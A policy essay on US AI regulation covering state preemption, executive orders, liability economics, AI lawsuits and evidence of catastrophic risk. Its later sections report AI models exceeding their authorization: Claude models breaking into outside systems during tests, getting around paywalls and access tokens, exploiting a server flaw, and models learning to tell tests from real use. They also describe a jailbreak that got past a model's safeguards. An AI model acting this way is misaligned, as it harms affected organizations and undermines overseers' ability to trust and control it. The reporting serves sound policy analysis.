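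Biased hiring is a well-documented harm, but addressing it does not require AI-specific rules. A law can forbid discriminatory decisions without referring to any model, and a rule that applied only above a computing threshold would miss the simple formulas that also discriminate.

Wang and colleagues' test doesn't show that existing employment law is enough, because it restricts only rules that select systems by technical features. They think that software for hiring, lending and tenant screening raises similar concerns about fairness and accountability, which regulators can address with common rules. Connecticut's notice to job applicants regulates a use of software, so it arguably doesn't have to meet the test's three conditions. The test therefore supports a few model rules for extreme dangers and broader rules for everyday uses, which is very different from Cato's position.

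### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium would have removed most state AI rules without replacing them. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained it to the public in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* while Congress debated it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The margin shows little support for a long moratorium without federal rules, though a senator could vote that way without wanting any particular AI law.

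In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (September 2025), Thierer urged Congress to act promptly on a national policy. According to a summary by the R Street Institute, he wanted it to override state efforts to address algorithmic bias through AI audits or impact assessments, while letting states keep their general laws on discrimination and consumer protection.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a federal review of those laws, and possible federal standards for reporting and disclosure. The Cato Institute notes that states could still enforce general laws that also apply to AI. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The privacy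 group EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the executive branch has no power to cancel state statutes.

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a framework for Congress to write the policy into law. According to the law firm Proskauer, the framework would have Congress override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, including laws on AI development and laws against using AI for something a person could lawfully do without it. That last provision would turn the technology-neutral argument into a limit on state power. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules and would leave that work to existing agencies, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes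 the Right Balance*.

The exceptions are large. States could still protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, decide where data centers go and control their own use of AI. The White House also wanted AI products to check users' ages in "commercially reasonable" ways and to include features that protect minors from self-harm. Cato objected that age checks threaten everyone's privacy. So even an administration committed to light regulation accepted some special rules for a narrower harm, probably because both parties support child safety.

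The White House also wanted to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models illegally. Proskauer notes that the proposal stops short of full immunity and leaves the limits unclear. But if liability is supposed to make AI-specific duties unnecessary, reducing it weakens the case for relying on existing law.

The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. In December 2025, with no change in the statutes, the Federal Trade Commission cancelled an order it had reached with Rytr, an AI writing service, during the Biden administration. The order had banned the service from generating customer reviews. The commission's new leaders said the order condemned a technology merely because someone might misuse it.

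### The turn toward reviewing frontier models

In June 2026 the administration began to treat the most capable models as a separate concern. Trump had backed away from an order on the subject in May over worries about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), but signed a revised version on June 2.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary review. Officials develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.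 According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

Trump's AI executive order changed the law less than it changed the administration's outlook, although Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, presented it as a major change. No company has to take part in the order's review of AI models, and by its own terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory licence or approval before release. Another section closely follows the existing-law approach by telling the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under fraud and computer crime statutes that don't mention AI. But the review selects models by their capability and examines them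 before anyone has broken a law, which technology-neutral rules don't do. The order's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Some supporters of light regulation feared that any new rules would lead to more. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, argued that if the administration changed course now, it would probably impose harsher rules when stronger models arrived. Meanwhile, Congress was considering its own proposals, including a bipartisan House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

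So far the administration has added more promises than legal duties. On September 29, after a series of safety failures at AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord uses the same tools as accountability rules but attaches no legal consequences to them. It mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

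### Who would have the information

The main objection to relying on existing law is that people must know what happened before they can use it, and a rejected applicant often doesn't. Even if she finds out and sues, she may struggle to show which company caused the problem. Wang and colleagues explain that a component's maker is usually liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. That rule works for a car's brakes, which remain distinct from the car. But when a vendor retrains a laboratory's model and a customer then adapts it, a court may have to reconstruct every change, at considerable expense, to decide who was responsible.

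With catastrophic risk, there may be no victim to bring a case until the disaster has happened. The developer may be the only one who knows that its model evaded controls during internal use. Thierer's proposal would also make everyday harms harder to prove, because audits and impact assessments are two of the main ways of producing evidence about bias.

Defenders of existing law can reply that it already provides ways to obtain information. A company facing a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and many regulators can demand records. Some disclosure duties also apply whatever technology is used. For example, US credit law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Governments can also hire people who understand the technology, as the March framework recommended for national security agencies. SIIA thought that self-assessments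 and greater transparency would provide enough accountability for most systems.

These are good answers once someone suspects a violation, but they don't help an applicant who has no suspicion. A notice like the one in credit law would help her. US employers generally don't have to explain a rejection, though, so a legislature would have to create that duty, even if the law never mentioned AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's own test would allow such a law, because the institute treats information gaps as a possible cause of market failure and so as a possible reason to regulate. Those who favor relying on existing law therefore have less reason to oppose a disclosure duty than any other kind of new duty.

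The reply is weaker for frontier models because lawsuits won't reveal a dangerous ability before release, and the June order lets the government look for one only if the developer agrees. Officials finalized the details of the review in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published them. People outside the government and the companies therefore couldn't check what the review required.

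## Whether lawsuits and existing statutes are enough

If companies had to pay for all the harm their AI systems caused, they would have good reason to prevent it, and governments would need few other rules. People who favor relying on existing law think lawsuits and general statutes come close enough to making companies pay in full. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful, and courts have begun to hear cases about AI.

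### Shavell's test

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984.

A company usually understands its product better than an official does, and liability lets the company choose its own precautions. A regulator who can't tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set one standard for all of them, so the safe firms spend too much on care and the dangerous ones too little. But officials sometimes know more. A government with classified knowledge of weapons may be better able than a software company to judge how much a chatbot's answer would help an attacker.

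**Ability to pay.** A company can lose only what it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if its assets fall short of the harm.

Those responsible for AI harms may escape a lawsuit if victims don't notice the harm, can't trace it to its source, or have each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

**Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulation costs money even if no accident ever happens, because companies have to comply with it and officials have to check that they do.

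In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit into a formula. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. The company's own expected cost is

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

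where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the company's assets. The term *min(h, y)* means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the company's cost leaves out part of the harm, and it takes too little care.

### Two examples

The figures in these two examples are invented. In the first, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. In the second, a lender's software overcharges 100,000 borrowers by $500 each. The lender could prevent this for $5 million, but it expects the borrowers to recover only 2 percent of their losses in court.

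| | Developer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million a year | 100,000 × $500 = $50 million |
| Expected liability | $5 billion ÷ 10,000 = $0.5 million a year | 2% of $50 million = $1 million |
| Cost of prevention | $2 million a year | $5 million |
| Net loss to society if the company does nothing | $8 million a year | $45 million |

Both companies save money by doing nothing. The developer's victims would certainly sue, but it could pay for only a twentieth of the damage. Hardly any of the lender's victims seek compensation, though it could easily pay them. Liability can therefore fail for both very large and very small harms, and fixing one failure may not fix the other.

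A class action, which joins many people's claims in one lawsuit, could change the lender's decision. If the lender expected to pay more than 10 percent of the borrowers' losses, the $5 million fix would save it money. Class actions over AI have already led to large payments. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of images copied from websites, settled a privacy class action for $50 million, Curl and Rozenshtein report. But in his survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell warns that when a harm affects millions of people continuously, measuring each victim's damages may cost more than controlling the harm another way.

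A state attorney general can sue without waiting for borrowers to notice their losses, and can often seek penalties as well as compensation. If the lender saw a one-in-five chance of a $25 million penalty, its expected cost would rise from $1 million to $6 million, again enough to justify the fix. The attorney general would still have to find out about the overcharging.

None of this would affect the developer, because its victims would already be taking everything it owned. More money would have to be available to pay their claims. The developer would buy the precaution if it and an insurer together had more than $20 billion at stake, since a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of losing that sum is an expected loss of $2 million a year. It has little reason to buy that much insurance voluntarily, because its premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims after it went bankrupt.

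A government could make the insurance compulsory. Shavell thinks this works well when insurers can see what precautions a company takes and charge careful companies less. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers may find it hard to price a kind of AI accident that has never happened.

Governments could also bar companies with too few assets from risky work. Shavell (2005) considers this a blunt tool, since it can exclude a small company whose product does more good than harm. A third option is a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer could never pay $100 billion, but it could pay $10 million a year, and it would buy the $2 million precaution if doing so ended the tax. To set the tax, however, officials would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only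 how much harm occurred. Under the more common negligence rule, it must also decide how much care was reasonable, which depends on how likely an accident was.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, ask whether insolvency and victims' reluctance to sue affect accident prevention in the same way. In Shavell's formula they don't. If the lender halved its overcharging, it would also halve its expected liability. But if the developer found a way to reduce the damage from a catastrophe from $100 billion to $20 billion, it would save nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. Liability therefore gives it no reason to pay for an emergency plan that would make a disaster smaller but still bankrupt the developer.

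Small developers have the least to lose in a lawsuit, so liability restrains them least. SB 53 also gives them the lightest duties, which makes sense only if their models are much less dangerous than those of the large companies.

### Using lawsuits and rules together

Shavell's model allows lawsuits and safety regulation to be used together. In his numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator doesn't know which ones are dangerous. If the regulator relies on a safety standard alone, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care.

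If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, liability alone works better than a required minimum of $86.12 in spending. Combining the two works better still, and the minimum can then drop to $70, because most companies spend more than that to avoid being liable. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to add anything, and the best minimum is again $86.12.

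Rules can therefore be lighter when lawsuits work better. In Shavell's model, liability alone is best only if companies can pay in full and victims always sue. But the model leaves out administrative costs, which he thought generally favored liability. A light rule that prevented very little harm might not be worth the cost of enforcing it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on AI in hiring began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools evaluate only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

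Existing law has allowed the case against Workday to proceed over the company's objections. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss it in 2024. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim on age discrimination, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join (Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes the order). In Shavell's terms, such notices raise the chance of suit because they reach people who may not have known they had a claim.

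On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims proceed as well, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't protect people in other states who applied for jobs there. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

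The ruling's treatment of vendors may matter most. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that under California law, a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If other courts agree, older applicants whom the retail chain's software marked down could sue the vendor as well as the chain.

But more than three years after Mobley sued, the June ruling did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. The case also relies heavily on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Federal support for that principle has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, backed Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on hiring software. It later deleted the guidance, and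 in April 2025 President Trump told the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

In January 2026 Workday went further and argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had already reached that conclusion. If that view prevailed, older applicants suing under federal law would have to show that someone meant to discriminate, which is hard to do when a formula produced the scores. Courts can therefore narrow protection under existing law without any change to the statute, a risk for states such as Colorado, which has largely returned to general discrimination law.

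According to Claims Journal, few job applicants have sued as Mobley did, even though surveys find that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used the software and that such cases are complicated to bring. This resembles the lender's situation more than the developer's.

### Chatbots and deaths

Families suing over chatbots have an advantage over rejected job applicants because they can often read the chatbot's messages to the person who died. But they have difficulty proving that the conversations caused the death.

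In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her son's suicide, alleging that its chatbots had misled him into believing they were real people. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims for product liability and deceptive practices to proceed (Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025)). In January 2026 the two sides agreed in principle to settle. A settlement can compensate a family, but it gives other courts no verdict on whether the product was defective.

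The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their case is now part of a larger proceeding. In late January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1, there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

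The plaintiffs in the consolidated California lawsuits against OpenAI say that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes these claims as traditional product liability theories applied to a new technology. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a legal blog post, details eight of the early cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, only two of whom were minors. A statute that protected only children would not have covered the other three, but product liability law has no age limit.

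Four of the eight cases also use negligence *per se*, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute can itself count as carelessness. New rules can therefore make lawsuits easier to win. A law requiring chatbots to respond to signs of suicide could give a court a definite standard to apply, unless the legislature reserved enforcement to the state.

The newest cases show how hard it can be to prove causation. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but a court will have to decide how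 much of the harm it caused.

In one coordinated case, the estate of Suzanne Adams is suing in California over her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who then killed himself. This is the Greenwich murder-suicide that came up in testimony on Connecticut's SB 5. OpenAI tried and failed to stop a separate federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The mother's case is also relevant to larger harms, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no relationship with the developer.

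Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and a San Francisco judge quickly ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). But she knew who was threatening her, while the future victims of a pathogen would not know they had a reason to go to court.

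### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general have begun using general consumer law on a larger scale. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

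The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action filed the day before makes similar complaints about data, so OpenAI faces both remedies that could have changed the lender's decision.

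Besides everyday harms, the complaints describe AI agents that committed computer crimes or acted against their users' intentions. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. General consumer statutes may therefore cover some of the same conduct as frontier laws, before it causes a catastrophe.

The states rely partly on OpenAI's own admissions and whistleblowers' revelations. A claim of deception also needs a statement to compare with the facts, and disclosure rules can supply one that states can enforce under general consumer law. A developer that published a safety framework under SB 53 and ignored it would be easier to accuse than one that had promised nothing.

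Federal agencies can also obtain information under existing statutes, without a law specific to AI. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots, Faegre Drinker reports.

### Proposals to widen liability

Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and deployers for harm to consumers or businesses. Foreign developers would have to name someone to receive legal papers in the United States before offering their systems there.

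Legally classifying AI as a product would spare families like Garcia's from having to argue in court that it is one. Letting both individuals and governments sue would also raise the chance that a company like the lender had to pay. The drawback is uncertainty for vendors, who can read a rule before designing a tool but may learn what a court considers defective only after years of litigation. They may drop useful features to be safe.

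In October 2026 a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Shavell's test supports a similar split, because easier lawsuits would restrain the lender much more than the developer.

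### Whether liability alone could restrain catastrophic risk

Liability could plausibly do more than the developer example suggests. Developers know their models better than regulators do, and no official list of tests can cover every danger. Shavell's model also assumes that companies weigh a small chance of ruin purely by its average cost, but the people who run a company may give far more weight to bankruptcy, prison or a disaster that would kill them too. On the other hand, founders who expect enormous profits from being first may accept the risk of ruin, since they could keep the gains and would not have to pay for most of the damage.

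To get around the limit on assets, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $50 million accident with the same cause as the possible catastrophe. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages to that accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by $10 million a year, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer could afford to pay those damages, so it would buy the $2 million precaution.

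This would work only if smaller accidents come before a catastrophe and have the same causes. A court would also have to estimate how bad things could have been, much as a regulator would. The award in this example is twenty times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages much above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so Congress or a state might have to replace part of the award with a fine.

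An attacker who misused a model to make a weapon could not pay for the deaths, so liability would work only if courts also held the developer responsible. Economists have long seen a case for making one party pay for harm done by another it can control, as employers do for their employees. But developers have much less control over their users than employers have over their staff. The White House's March 2026 framework would also limit developers' exposure to state penalties in such cases. No form of liability could cover extinction, because no court would be left to award damages.

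Weil's approach also depends on courts learning about the smaller accidents, and some accidents inside a company may have no plaintiff to bring them to court. So even a policy that relied mainly on lawsuits to prevent catastrophe would need some duty to disclose warning signs, such as SB 53's incident-reporting requirement.

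## How strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is, and what it justifies

In 2026, AI companies and government testers published far more evidence about dangerous AI than legislators had when they wrote SB 53. Some of it concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and some concerns loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other, because a perfectly obedient model could still help a terrorist.

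The strength of the evidence also depends on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from an incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for harm to about a tenth of the world's population. The evidence for a disaster of SB 53's size is much better than the evidence for extinction.

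### Cyberattacks and Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 organizations so they could repair their software before others had similar tools.

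A company has reasons to advertise the power of its products, so outside tests are more informative. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a person about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. AISI found that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no other model had completed.

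AI models' cyber abilities have grown faster than their testers at AISI expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

But the simulated networks were easy targets. They had no human defenders, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concludes that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage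 at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so they may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These tests are good evidence that misuse could make attacks on poorly defended organizations cheaper and more frequent. Few such attacks would do a billion dollars of damage. A catastrophe would probably require an attacker to break into well-defended infrastructure or hit many targets at once, and the tests measured neither. The same skills help defenders, who had them before attackers did in this case.

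### The order against Fable

The US government soon had to decide how to act on such evidence without a law written for the purpose. On June 9, a week after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.

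On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon who had "jailbroken" Fable by finding prompts that got around its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to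 problems with the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the researchers' report, but its account is more detailed than the government's.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised federal testers earlier access to its most capable models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

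The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. Export law covers the "release" of technology such as source code, but someone using a chatbot sees only its answers. A company challenged the order in court on June 23. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

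The episode is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, whether from misuse or loss of control, because nobody has shown publicly that the jailbreak made a serious attack easier. But the episode also weakens the argument for relying on existing law. Officials withdrew a product worldwide without a frontier statute, using a confidential letter and evidence that outsiders could not examine. Even Anthropic, which supports a government power to block models, objected that the order did not follow a transparent process set out in statute. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the order, even if justified, exposed a lack of preparation. Agencies can't build technical expertise in days or months, so he wants Congress to start before anyone knows how serious the danger will become.

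### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the other main misuse worry. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, which used a harmless virus to imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

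The main test was whether participants could finish three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

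The null result offers only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

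The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn beginners into capable virologists. It doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a late-2026 model, and the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case. However, they gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Models that exceeded their instructions

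The best evidence on loss of control comes from models that went beyond what they were asked to do. In one AISI exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

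Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models may therefore have treated real systems as part of the exercise, which makes these cases harder to interpret than AISI's. Anthropic missed one of the four in its first search of its records, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

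Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behavior on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. A false tip could waste detectives' time or mislead a family, but it has little to do with catastrophe of either kind. The cases where Claude got around restrictions are more relevant, because a dangerous loss of control would begin that way.

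Such a catastrophe would also require a model that could do enormous damage and resist people's attempts to stop it. In April, Anthropic said it did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to get work done. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from the previous year's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic was judging its own products in both cases, although the research group METR independently reviewed the 2025 report. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

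The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's group of experts published in February 2026, reached a similar view before Mythos appeared. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The report also noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons.

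### Why experts' estimates differ so much

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged.

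These figures show that many informed people take the danger seriously. But they are opinions, and they mix misuse with loss of control, so a legislator can't use them to decide which duty would help. Chin also observes that writers on extinction mostly argue in vague and abstract terms and seldom describe the steps from today's systems to a disaster.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe had stayed constant since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, four years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 53 percent. The chance has surely not stayed constant, because the models keep changing.

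Forecasters can break a disaster into steps and multiply the chances of each, but small disagreements about the steps can then produce a large disagreement about the total. If a disaster needs five steps, someone who gives each a 50 percent chance gets a total of about 3 percent. Someone who gives each 10 percent gets 0.001 percent, about 3,000 times less.

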